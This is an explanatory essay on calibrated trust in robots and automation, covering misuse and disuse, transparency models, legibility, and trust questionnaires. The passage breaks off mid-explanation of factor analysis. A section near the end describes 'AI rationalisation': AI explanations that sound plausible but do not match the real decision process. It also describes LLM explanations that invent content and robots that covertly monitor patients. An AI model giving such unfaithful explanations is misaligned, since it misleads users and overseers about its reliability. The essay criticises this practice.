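# Calibrated trust in robots: how transparency affects whether people rely on autonomous systems appropriately

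## Trust, reliance and what calibration means

Calibrated trust in a robot is trust that matches what the robot can do. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and developed from experience with automation in aviation and the process industries. People sometimes leave tasks to a machine that cannot handle them, and sometimes turn down help from a machine that would have done better than they do. Researchers most often propose transparency as the remedy, which means letting the person see what the robot is doing, why, what it will do next and how sure it is. Transparency helps only if it changes what the person believes about the robot and that change leads them to rely on it at the right moments.

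Research on trust in robots took many of its cases from aviation. On 2 July 1994 USAir Flight 1016, a DC-9 carrying 57 people, flew into a microburst (a violent downdraught from a thunderstorm) on its approach to Charlotte, North Carolina. The crash killed 37 passengers. Some roboticists describe the accident as a case of too little trust. In their version, an alert system on the ground warned the air traffic controller three times of wind shear (a sudden change in wind velocity), but the controller did not trust the system and passed on only one warning, which never reached the crew.

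The official record supports this reading only in part. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Flight Into Terrain During Missed Approach* (1995) lists four probable causes. Three concern the pilots, who continued into severe storm activity, recognised the wind shear late and did not set the attitude and thrust they needed to escape it. The fourth is that air traffic control did not pass on hazard information in real time. A contributing factor was the tower supervisor's failure to ensure that all controllers knew of the wind shear alerts and reported them. The board's *Safety Recommendation*, a letter to the US aviation regulator, blames a combination of procedures and a breakdown in communication inside the tower. The board does not list a controller's mistrust of the alerts as a cause. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Whichever way you slice it*, a wind shear alert went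 out to all aircraft, but on a frequency that the crew did not hear.

There is also a hint of overtrust in the accident. In its letter, the NTSB worried that repetitive simulator training leads crews to rely on the aircraft's own alert system to identify wind shear. On Flight 1016, that system gave no alert as the plane entered the wind shear, because its software logic was inadequate. The accident is therefore weak evidence that undertrust kills. It does illustrate that when a warning is not passed on, separate evidence is needed to show that mistrust was the reason.

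### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The boundaries between robots, automation and autonomous systems are not sharp. A robot is a machine with a body that acts in a physical and usually changeable environment. Automation is the wider category. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on robots relies on heavily, defines it as any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. A wind shear alert is therefore automation, although it has no body. An autonomous system can, to some degree, govern itself and respond to situations that its designers did not program in advance.

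Reliance is the observable act of leaving a task to a robot or following its advice. Trust is a person's willingness to do so when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if the robot fails. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the robot, above all its ability at the task, that justify relying on it. A person may trust a robot more or less than its trustworthiness warrants.

Trust requires both uncertainty and the possibility of loss. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that trust is not a relevant attitude when the agent's ability to help is certain. Someone who watches a demonstration with nothing at stake can form an opinion of the robot, but has nothing to entrust to it.

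Researchers have never agreed on one definition of trust. Some treat it as a belief or expectation, such as the probability a person assigns to a future event. The most widely used definition, published in 1995 by the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, expecting the other to do something important, even if it cannot monitor or control the other. Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Others define trust as the act of making oneself vulnerable, or as the vulnerable position that results.

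To reconcile these, Lee and See borrow a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a nurse believes that a delivery robot finds the right ward nineteen times in twenty, has a favourable attitude to it, and intends to send the next batch of samples with it. Then the lift breaks down, and she carries the samples herself. If trust is the act of relying, she has stopped trusting the robot, which seems wrong because her view of it has not changed.

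The gap between defining trust as an attitude and defining it as a willingness is narrower. Wisniewski and colleagues note that both sides have a name for the attitude, "perceived trustworthiness", and that this attitude guides the willingness. Lee and See still prefer to define trust as the attitude because workload and self-confidence can also shape an intention. That concern is fair, and it applies much more strongly to definitions that equate trust with behaviour.

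Roboticists who want a machine to estimate its user's trust define trust more technically, as a latent variable with several dimensions, which nobody can observe directly and which must be inferred from its effects. In their causal model, the robot's past behavior changes the person's trust, and that trust affects whether the person next relies on the robot in an uncertain environment. This definition leaves open whether trust is a belief or an attitude. An observer who sees both the robot's behavior and the person's reliance can estimate the trust, but the estimate will be wrong to the extent that something other than trust caused the reliance.

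### Whether a machine is a fit object of trust

Some philosophers would reject the phrase "trust in a robot" because they think a person can trust only someone who is capable of betrayal. You have grounds to feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but not when a ladder breaks, even if you are angry about it. Trust in this sense responds to the other party's good will or sense of obligation. A robot has neither, so on this view people can only rely on it.

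Lee and See grant that automation lacks intentions and that loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people. Mayer and his co-authors had grounded trust in the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence. For machines, Lee and See use three counterparts: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent). Only purpose raises a problem about good will, and they answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions even though it has none of its own.

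The stronger reply seems to be that calibration requires less than the philosophers' notion of trust. It requires only a state of the person that can be too high or too low for the facts and that helps to explain when the person hands over a task. Willingness to rely fits that description, whatever one calls it, and there is some evidence that it helps to explain delegation. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some delegated to an automatic controller, and others to the same controller in the belief that it was a human operator. Participants' trust was more closely related to delegation when they thought they were dealing with a machine than when they thought it was a person.

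Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013), in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, distinguish trust in a robot's intentions from trust in its ability, and note that a person can have either without the other. People readily attribute motives and personality to machines, even on evidence as slight as the curve of a robot vacuum cleaner's path. One soldier in Iraq ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to rescue his robot. Such feelings may be sincere, but calibration concerns only whether the robot can do its job, and they provide no information about that.

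### Misuse, disuse and the match between trust and ability

Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures of reliance their usual names in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so it drifted off course and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

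Both words describe behaviour. The matching words for trust are overtrust, meaning trust above what the robot's ability warrants, and undertrust, meaning trust below it. Lee and See, who call undertrust "distrust", draw a graph with the automation's ability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below.

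A user can be calibrated in this sense and still misjudge a robot's chance of success on every task. Suppose the robot succeeds at 90% of its tasks in good light and 50% in poor light, and three quarters of its tasks occur in good light. Its overall success rate is 80%. A user who expects an 80% chance of success whatever the light is right about the average, but underestimates the robot by 10 percentage points in good light and overestimates it by 30 in poor light.

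This user lacks resolution, which is how much trust differs between situations in which the robot's ability differs. With poor resolution, a large change in ability produces only a small change in trust. A user with good resolution would expect about 90% in good light and about 50% in poor light. A user can also have good resolution without being calibrated to the average. Someone who expects 70% in good light and 30% in poor light is right about the 40-point difference but undertrusts the robot in both situations.

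Lee and See add another property of trust, specificity. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts a robot's functions to different degrees, such as its navigation more than its grip. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the robot's ability, not just long-run ones. A user who notices within seconds that dusk has made the cameras unreliable has high temporal specificity. A user who takes several months to learn that the robot is worse in winter has lower temporal specificity, even though the belief is correct.

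This is why raising trust is a bad design goal on its own. A display that raised our user's expectation from 80% to 90% in all conditions would fix the error in good light but worsen the larger error in poor light. Lee and See's design advice includes the line "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

### Why people rely more or less than they trust

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities, and says that the absence of both misuse and disuse reflects it. That is a reasonable ideal, but inferring trust from behaviour is unreliable, because trust is only one of the factors that determine whether a person relies on a machine.

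Workload can keep people from relying on automation they trust. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. A heavy workload can also make people rely on automation more. In experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants who had several other tasks while monitoring a highly reliable automatic system tended to miss its failures. In another study, people whose only task was monitoring detected almost all the failures. Later experiments with experienced pilots, and with rarer faults, also found that participants with several tasks tended to miss failures.

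Those missed failures may reflect overtrust, but Lee and See also report Moray's alternative explanation that a busy person who checks a reliable system only occasionally may be sensibly weighing the time checking takes against the chance of a fault. The behaviour looks the same either way, so telling the two apart would require knowing what else the person could have done with the time and how much harm a missed failure caused.

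Risk can completely override trust. Ososky and colleagues give the example of bomb disposal, where a soldier might always choose to send the robot, however confident the soldier is of being able to disarm the bomb by hand. This choice doesn't imply that the soldier rates the robot highly, because the soldier may prefer to risk even a clumsy, slow robot rather than a person.

Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own skill. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators tend to choose manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust in the system is low, and the automatic controller when their self-confidence is low. Lee and See's review includes two further studies of this effect. In one, drivers who used an imperfect navigation aid lost more trust after its errors, and relied on it less, in a city they knew than in one they did not. In the familiar city they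 had, or thought they had, a better alternative. In the other, by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed at exactly the same level, so no difference in ability could justify their preference.

Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. A user can judge the robot accurately and still rely on it at the wrong times because they overestimate their own skill.

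### When reliance is appropriate

Whether a person was right to rely on a robot depends on how well each can do the task. Ososky and colleagues say the person should use the robot for tasks it performs better or more safely, and keep the tasks it performs poorly. They add that the robot may be poor at some tasks that the human does even worse. A low success rate is therefore not in itself a reason to refuse a robot's help.

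It helps to write the rule out. Let $p_R$ be the chance that the robot succeeds at the task in hand, and $p_H$ the chance that the person would succeed alone. Let $V$ be the value of success, $C_R$ the cost of a failure by the robot and $C_H$ the cost of a failure by the person. Relying on the robot is appropriate when its expected result is the better one:

$$p_R V - (1 - p_R)\,C_R \;>\; p_H V - (1 - p_H)\,C_H$$

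If a failure costs the same whoever fails, the rule reduces to $p_R > p_H$: let the one more likely to succeed do the task. If the costs differ, it can point the other way. Give the bomb disposal robot a 50% chance of success and the soldier 70%, let success be worth 1, and let a failure cost 1 when it destroys the robot and 10 when it kills the soldier. The robot's expected result is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The soldier's is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. Sending the robot is right, although it is more likely to fail. (The effort of setting up and supervising the robot counts against it as a further cost.)

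Under this rule, whether a decision is appropriate depends on what the person could expect, not on how things turned out. Lee and See likewise say that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some of the outcomes will be wrong. A user who relies on the robot in good light will see it fail at one task in ten, but none of those failures is misuse.

Suppose that the user of that robot, working alone, succeeds at 70% of tasks in any light, and that all failures are equally serious. The robot is better than the user in good light (90% against 70%) and worse in poor light (50% against 70%). Four ways of using the robot give the following results.

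| How the user relies on the robot | Success in good light (75% of tasks) | Success in poor light (25% of tasks) | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Only in good light | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| On three quarters of tasks, picked at random | 85% | 55% | 77.5% |

Always relying on the robot scores ten points higher than never relying on it, so a user who knows only the robot's average should hand over every task. Relying on it only in good light adds five more points, which come from choosing the right tasks. The user in the last row relies on the robot just as often, but on the wrong tasks, and does worse than someone who always relies on it. Studies that report only how often people relied on a robot cannot distinguish this user from the one who relies on it only in good light.

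The example also shows how accurate trust has to be. In good light, any expectation of the robot above 70% leads to the right decision, so a user who expects 99% overtrusts the robot but loses nothing. In poor light, any expectation below 70% leads to the right decision. An error in trust does harm only when it makes the user wrong about whether the robot is better at the task than they are. The user who expects 80% everywhere makes that error only in poor light. The threshold changes if the robot's failures do more damage than the user's. If each of the robot's failures also ruined goods worth more than twice as much as a success, while the user's own failures ruined nothing, the user should do every task alone, even in good light.

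To gain the last five points, the user has to know fairly reliably which situation they are in. Suppose the user misreads the light in some fraction $e$ of cases, equally often in both directions. Each misreading lowers the chance of success on that task by 20 percentage points, so overall success is 85% minus 20 points times $e$. At $e = 0.25$ the advantage over always relying on the robot is gone, and a user who misreads the light more often than that would do better to ignore it and always rely. In this example people can see how bright it is. With real robots, the condition that matters is often harder for a bystander to see, such as a dirty lens or a poor estimate of the robot's own position. Designers intend transparency to supply that information, by showing the person the conditions that limit the robot or its confidence estimate for the current task.

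## What a transparent robot shows, and why that does not make it trustworthy

A robot can show people a lot of information without helping them decide whether to rely on it. A search rover's screen might show its speed, heading and live camera picture, but not that dust on the heat sensor has halved the rover's chance of detecting a survivor. Designers therefore need a way to sort the information a robot could disclose.

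### Three levels of disclosure

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the SAT model, which several later experiments use. They wrote for the US Army, after studies in which operators doubted a machine's actions because they could not tell what state it was in or why it was acting that way. The model's three levels follow Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next.

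Suppose that a tracked rover is searching a collapsed building for survivors. Its display might carry these messages:

| SAT level | What the display covers | Message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Searching ground floor. Battery 60%. Next: room 4." |
| 2 | The reasoning behind those actions, and the constraints on them | "Room 4 before room 5: heat reading near room 4, rubble across the door of room 5." |
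| 3 | Projected outcomes, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "Arrival in 6 minutes. 50% chance of detecting a survivor if one is there, because of dust on the heat sensor." |

The level 1 message would be the same if the sensor were clean. The operator can learn only from the level 3 message that the rover is likely to do badly in this room, and this kind of knowledge gives trust its resolution.

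In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. But Chen and colleagues treat the SAT levels as separate aspects of transparency, so a display can leave one out. An operator with seconds to decide, for example, may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The SAT levels also overlap, since Chen and colleagues list the robot's past performance under both level 2 and level 3.

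The worked example is the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot meant to accompany soldiers on foot reconnaissance. At level 1, its display shows its progress on its tasks, so that a soldier can compare its plan with the orders. At level 2, icons appear over a map of possible routes. A hazard icon marks, for instance, rough ground where the robot could overheat, and a green eye marks a clear line of sight. A blue phone mast means that the robot lacks information about signal strength, which a soldier who knows the area may be able to supply. Level 3 adds trends in the robot's resources and the uncertainty of its projections.

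Reading all this takes attention. Chen and colleagues expect an operator's workload to grow with the amount on the screen, and they favour graphics that combine several facts. In a design by Kilgore and Voshell for people who supervise several unmanned vehicles, a larger icon means the vehicle will reach the target sooner, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. The operator can then see at a glance why the planner did not choose the nearest vehicle.

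Experimenters have not agreed on what counts as more transparency. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, compared five studies that varied transparency across three or four levels. In one, by Wright and colleagues, the agent only recommended a new path for a convoy at the lowest level. At the next level it gave the reason, dense fog, and at the highest it added that the fog report was an hour old. Adding the report's age seems to have made the message more ambiguous, perhaps because people had to guess whether the fog had lifted. Mercado and colleagues used their highest level to warn that the fog's effect on speed was uncertain, while Selkowitz and colleagues used their third level for predicted outcomes and a fourth for uncertainty. "High transparency" therefore meant different things in different studies, so mixed results across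 them are to be expected.

### Disclosure about the person

The SAT model covers what a robot discloses about itself and its task. A year earlier, *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) had defined transparency more broadly. For robot-to-human transparency, it lists four things for the user to understand: the robot's purpose, its current task and progress, how it makes decisions, and what it senses in its surroundings.

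One of his examples is a rescue robot that hovers over the same spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the display shows that the robot has reached the stage of checking a victim for life signs, but it suggests a fault if the display shows that the robot should be returning to base. In another example, the robot combines satellite images with ground sensors to locate an emergency. An operator who understands this has a reason to take over navigation after hearing that the ground sensors are compromised.

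Lyons's other heading is robot-of-human transparency, which means disclosing what the robot registers about the person. This includes how tasks are divided between the robot and the human, and how much autonomy the robot currently has. It also includes the person's state, such as workload, distress or fatigue. Suppose the rover's software infers from slow replies that its operator is overloaded, and starts choosing rooms without asking. Unless the display reports both the inference and the change, the operator may assume the rover is still waiting for their approval. The inference may also be wrong. The operator may have replied slowly because they were on the radio to the ambulance crew, and they can't correct the mistake unless they can see it.

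Lyons expects people to learn a robot's purpose and decision methods largely through training, so much of the information he lists would not need to appear on the screen. He also advises caution about experiments in which novices spend only a few minutes with a robot, since a deep understanding of the robot could change how they rely on it.

### Explanations, movements and understanding

Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) distinguish several easily confused terms in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*. A robot is explainable if it can communicate the reasons for its decisions. It is interpretable if it can reveal the inner workings of the models that control it, which takes more detail. A robot's movements also provide evidence, and they are legible if an observer can work out the robot's goal from them. They are predictable if they match what an observer who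 already knows the goal would expect.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, put the difference into formulas. Let $g^*$ be the robot's actual goal, $s$ the context, $\xi$ its path in $N$ steps, and $p_H$ a model of what a human observer expects. Predictability is the average log-probability per step of the whole path, given the goal. Legibility at time $\tau$ is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal after watching the path so far:

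$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{N}\log p_H(\xi \mid g^*, s) \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{leg}}(\tau) = p_H(g^* \mid \xi_{[0,\tau]}, s)$$

A path's overall legibility is a weighted average of $\ell_{\text{leg}}$ over time, with more weight on early moments, because people benefit from recognising the goal early.

Legibility and predictability can conflict. Suppose the rover is heading for the left of two neighbouring doors, and a bystander thinks either door equally likely. For simplicity, the first stretch of the path counts as a single step. A straight start has a probability of 0.6 if the goal is the left door and 0.5 if it is the right one. After watching it, the bystander gives the left door a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. A wide swing to the left has a probability of only 0.1 if the goal is the left door, but 0.01 if it is the right one, so it raises the bystander's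 probability to about 91%. The swing is far more legible than the straight start but far less predictable. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest that a robot should reveal its goal early without straying far from what people expect, and use signals such as lights or speech only for the ambiguity that remains.

None of these properties guarantees that anyone understands the robot. Definitions of transparency can obscure this. Chen and colleagues define transparency as a quality of the interface, while Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of what the machine is doing and intends to do. Under Bhaskara's definition, a display that nobody understands is not transparent, so it makes no sense to ask whether transparency improves understanding. If transparency refers only to what the robot makes available, experiments can test whether it improves understanding.

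*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports two such experiments. The robot, R5, is a cheap tracked machine that roams an enclosure looking for people. It is controlled by a plan with six "drives", in order of priority: sleep, protect the motors, keep scanning while moving, detect humans, avoid obstacles and roam. A screen shows the drives and highlights each one when it becomes active. The robot's software executes this plan directly, so the screen shows its actual decision process.

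In the online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 and a researcher. The video included the plan display, unexplained, for 23 of them and left it out for the other 22. Participants then wrote down, among other things, what they thought the robot's task was and why it stopped. One researcher marked the answers without knowing which group they came from and gave each participant a score out of 6. The average was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it (p = 0.0065), a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations.

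The second experiment took place at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched the actual robot for at least three minutes with the monitor either on or off. Again, those who saw the display understood the robot better (p = 0.0013). The researchers could not match the groups this time. Those who saw the display were on average eight years younger, and 9 of the 27 had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 5 of the 28 others. The online groups were well matched, though, so these differences probably do not account for the whole effect.

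Participants in the online experiment were about as likely to say they understood the robot's objective without the display (68%) as with it (74%), although those who had the display gave answers that were almost twice as accurate. Many participants in these experiments credited R5 with goals and abilities far more complex than its real ones. People can evidently misunderstand a robot without noticing, so researchers cannot establish that a display works by asking users whether they understand the robot.

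The display did not change people's ratings of the robot's intelligence, but 65% of online participants who saw it said that R5 was thinking, compared with 36% of those who did not. The experiments are good evidence that disclosure can improve beliefs, but they do not show how those beliefs affect trust and reliance, because the questionnaire had no item on trust and nobody had to rely on R5. Wortham and Rogers report in *The Muttering Robot* that a robot that speaks its decisions aloud also improved understanding significantly in initial experiments, so the improvement does not seem to require a screen.

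### Different people need different disclosures

Whether a disclosure is useful depends on who receives it. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez gives the example of a companion robot in health care. A lonely patient may not want to know how the robot produces its replies, but health workers and regulators need to know whether those replies could harm a vulnerable person. A developer who wants to fix a fault needs to know the actual decision process.

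IEEE 7001-2021, a technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, grades an autonomous system's transparency separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. For users, level 1 requires accessible documentation and level 2 requires interactive training material. At level 3, users can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs.

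A rover could score 3 for transparency to its operator and 0 for transparency to a survivor under the rubble, who sees only a lit machine approaching. The grades describe what the makers provide, not how well anyone understands it or how well the rover works, so a rover that misses half the survivors can still earn the top grade.

### Able or unable, transparent or opaque

Transparency and ability can vary independently, which gives four cases.

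| | Able at the task | Unable at the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparent | The person can see that relying on the robot is justified. Trust that was too low should rise. | The person can see the weakness. Trust that was too high should fall. |
| Opaque | The person has only reputation, appearance and past results to go on, and may leave a good robot unused. | The person has the same poor evidence, and may rely on the robot until it fails. |

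R5 belongs in the top right cell if the task is to find survivors. It detects people with a passive infrared sensor, which responds to heat, and then tries to confirm the find by getting the person to move in front of it. Wortham and colleagues concede that this is not very accurate, and an animal would pass the same test. A visitor who reads the display correctly learns that the "detect human" drive means only that something warm has moved. Anyone hoping to use R5 after an earthquake should trust it less after learning this. Although the display has worked, R5 would need a better sensor or a rewritten plan to get better at finding people. Wortham and colleagues call the user's need for a good model of the robot "orthogonal" to the work of verifying what the robot does.

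Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency." They predicted low trust in unreliable automation, moderate trust in somewhat unreliable automation, and high trust only in perfectly reliable automation. This was a hypothesis, and I think it is the right one to test.

Writing about institutions, notably in her 2002 Reith Lectures, and in later talks, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that more trust is a poor aim. In her view, people should trust those who are trustworthy and not those who aren't, so they need evidence that helps them tell the two apart. She doubts that openness alone supplies this evidence, because an organisation can become less secretive by publishing a great deal and still deceive people.

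A rise in trust is weak evidence that a display informs operators. Suppose that half the rovers in a fleet find 90% of the survivors they pass and the other half find 50%. An operator who knows the fleet's record but cannot tell the rovers apart expects any given rover to find 70%. An honest display that identifies the good and poor rovers raises this expectation to 90% for half of them and lowers it to 50% for the rest, so average trust stays at 70%. Any honest display leaves average trust unchanged if the operator was already right about the average and interprets the display correctly. If average trust rises, either the operators undertrusted the rovers at the start or the display persuades them without informing them.

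A second display, with confident wording and attractive graphics, might raise the operator's expectation to 90% for the good rovers and 80% for the poor ones. Average trust would rise by 15 points, but the operator would overestimate the poor rovers by 30 points instead of 20. An experiment that used only good rovers could not distinguish the two displays, because both would raise expectations from 70% to 90%. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators perceived transparent agents as more trustworthy, and that task performance improved as the agents became more transparent. The performance finding is more relevant, because the trust finding is about perception, and whether it is good news depends on how capable the agents were.

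### When the robot's purpose changes the answer

The purpose of transparency is easy to state for a search rover, because the operator and the designer both want to find survivors. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, argue that the relation between transparency, trust and usefulness depends on the robot's purpose. Wortham and Theodorou (2017) repeat the claim in a journal version, *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, and emphasize settings outside industry.

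They contrast the simple view that a more transparent robot earns more trust and is therefore more useful with the idea that people need trust only for what they cannot see, so transparency reduces the need for it. If a robot's usefulness depends on how much people trust it, as a companion robot's may, transparency could make it less useful. A patient who watches the companion's plan light up on a screen may stop thinking of it as someone who cares, and no longer find it comforting. They are not sure this would happen, and they note that television keeps people company although everybody knows it has no mind. They also expect that a robot can be both transparent and emotionally engaging, and describe planned experiments to test this.

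Companion robots are an exception to the rule that transparency changes only the user's evidence. Success in comforting someone depends partly on what that person believes, so a display that changes the belief can also change how well the robot comforts them. By contrast, no display makes a heat sensor more sensitive. This exception still gives designers little excuse for keeping a companion robot opaque. Wortham and colleagues mention robots that offer company while covertly monitoring the patient's well-being. A patient who confides in such a robot is relying on it for company while it also monitors them, and an illusion that improves the company also hides the surveillance.

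Opacity causes problems even when a robot works well. In a 2006 hospital study that Wortham and colleagues cite, nurses kept asking whether a robot was supposed to behave as it did or whether they had done something wrong. Some mistook correct behaviour for errors. Because the robot was able but opaque, a display could have justifiably raised their trust in it.

### Whether openness is part of being trustworthy

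Many people would say that openness helps make a robot trustworthy. Britain's *Principles of Robotics*, which the research council EPSRC published in 2011, state that designers should not deceive vulnerable users and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Pagliarani and colleagues include openness in their definition of trustworthiness, which is the extent to which a robot's body, behaviour and communicative cues support appropriate reliance. They say a trustworthy robot needs three things: safety, which keeps physical risk within limits; behavioural intelligibility, which covers legibility and predictability; and perceptual alignment, which means that people's expectations match the robot's real capabilities.

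If a robot is closed to inspection, nobody outside the company can confirm that it works well, even if it is excellent, and nobody can establish what went wrong after an accident. R5's software stores a record of every step of its plan on a server. If the robot struck someone, an investigator could use this log to find out why. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson add that watching a robot's decisions in real time could also help developers fix bugs. An operator who expects inspection also has a reason to maintain the robot properly.

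In each of these examples, though, the robot improves only because somebody acts. A developer reads the log and repairs the fault, or a manager who fears an inquiry pays for maintenance. If nobody reads the log, the robot is as dangerous as before. Submitting to checks can be part of what makes a company trustworthy, because trust in a company depends partly on its conduct, but it is a poor substitute for a robot's ability to do its job.

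The framework of Pagliarani and colleagues itself shows how far apart these qualities lie. For safety in contact with people, they compare the contact force $F_c$ with the maximum $F_c^{\max}$ that is allowable in the context:

$$\rho_F = 1 - \frac{F_c}{F_c^{\max}}$$

A negative margin means that the robot has exceeded the limit. If the limit is 100 newtons and an arm strikes someone with 150, the margin is −0.5. The arm may still be perfectly predictable, following exactly the same path every time, because the margin doesn't take into account what an observer expects. An observer who sees the blow coming can step aside, which reduces the risk but not the force of the arm's movement. A robot that can hardly hurt anyone, on the other hand, may move in ways that nobody can anticipate.

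The objection does succeed for tasks that people and robots carry out together. Pagliarani and colleagues describe an assistive arm whose movement does not reveal whether it will hand over a cup or set it down, so the person cannot time their grasp and the handover suffers. In such a task, legibility is part of the robot's ability, much as clear speech is part of an interpreter's. For most other purposes, it is better to keep transparency and trustworthiness separate. If trustworthiness included transparency by definition, an incompetent robot would earn a higher trustworthiness score for being open, and the score would no longer indicate whether to rely on it.

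### Explanations that only reassure

The displays described so far have been mostly honest. Páez discusses a technique called AI rationalisation, in which a system explains its behaviour as a human might have explained the same behaviour. The explanation is not meant to describe the actual decision process. It comes quickly, makes sense to people without technical training, and leaves them more satisfied, more confident and more willing to use the system. However, Páez observes that, strictly speaking, such explanations are false and carry no disclaimer.

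He distinguishes the subjective trust this produces from objective trust, which comes from making sure the robot's decisions are warranted. A plausible story may be harmless when the robot is just casual company, but he argues that in medicine, law or finance, the reasons it gives must match the process that produced the decision.

An explanation is evidence that a decision is right only if it is more likely to appear with right decisions than with wrong ones. An explanation that always looks reassuring therefore gives the operator no evidence. Suppose that 70% of the rover's reports that a room is empty are correct. If a fluent justification accompanies every report, the operator should still expect 70% of them to be correct. Now suppose that the rover gives a faithful account of its sensor readings, and that the readings look sound in 90% of the correct reports but only 30% of the wrong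 ones. When the readings look sound, the operator's estimate that the report is correct should rise to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09), or 87.5%. When they do not, it should fall to 25%, and someone should search the room again.

Large language models (LLMs) make it easy to produce fluent justifications. Mazzola and colleagues see promise in robots that use LLMs to explain their behaviour in real time, but warn that these explanations can include inventions and can fail to reflect the reasoning that led to the action. The explanations may also be so wordy that they disrupt the interaction. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that the way a system presents its confidence changes how people use it, so even an accurate display can cause problems.

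Mazzola and colleagues propose aiming for "justified trust", which is confidence in a robot whose actual capabilities meet people's expectations and which communicates enough for people to understand its behaviour. They want robots to combine transparency with "human awareness", meaning models of human thought and social behaviour that a robot can use to interpret people's actions. They argue that without human awareness, a robot's explanations will not suit the person receiving them and may be far too technical or come at the wrong moment, while a robot with social skill but no transparency can produce blind trust. Human awareness alone does not give Lyons's robot-of-human transparency, which requires the robot to tell people what it has inferred about them as well as act on it.

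This position paper reports no experiment. Its claim that mutual understanding will reduce overtrust is plausible for a capable robot that gives honest explanations. However, its definition of trustworthiness is problematic because it includes appearance and social behaviour along with capacity, reliability and safety. A friendly face may well lead people to trust a robot, but it does not justify that trust unless friendliness is part of the robot's job.

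Pagliarani and colleagues treat appearance mainly as a source of error. They note that makers of home robots use expressive faces, plush surfaces and selected demonstration videos, which build trust before a customer has seen what the robot can do. Evidence of failure does not always undo this effect. In one experiment they cite, participants who could see that a home robot was faulty rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but still did what it asked, even when the request touched on private matters or the result was irreversible.

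One proposal is for new owners to go through structured first sessions in which they experience the robot's limits before using it unsupervised. Another is to measure the gap between what users think a robot can do and what tests show it can do. Overestimates and underestimates would be reported separately because they have different consequences and remedies. For a humanoid that hands cups of water to elderly hospital patients, measuring the gap would mean comparing the contact force a patient expects from its arms with the force they actually exert.

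## Measuring trust with questionnaires

To find out whether patients expect too much of a robot, researchers first need to measure what the patients expect. Observing behavior is a poor substitute for measuring trust, because workload, risk and self-confidence also affect how much people rely on a robot. Researchers therefore usually use a questionnaire whose answers add up to a trust score. This is the most direct way to measure an attitude, but it works only if the questions are about trust in the robot and people understand them as intended.

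### How researchers build a scale

If a questionnaire asks only "Do you trust this robot?", one person may answer about its competence and another about its safety, and there are no other answers to offset a careless one. A scale instead combines several questions or statements, called items. Its developers first write many more items than they need, drawing on theory, earlier questionnaires or interviews. Developers often word some items so that agreement indicates less trust, because some people agree with almost anything.

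A few hundred people then answer all the items, and the developers use factor analysis to see which answers go together. The method assumes that each answer depends partly on a hidden quality, called a factor:

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + \varepsilon_i$$

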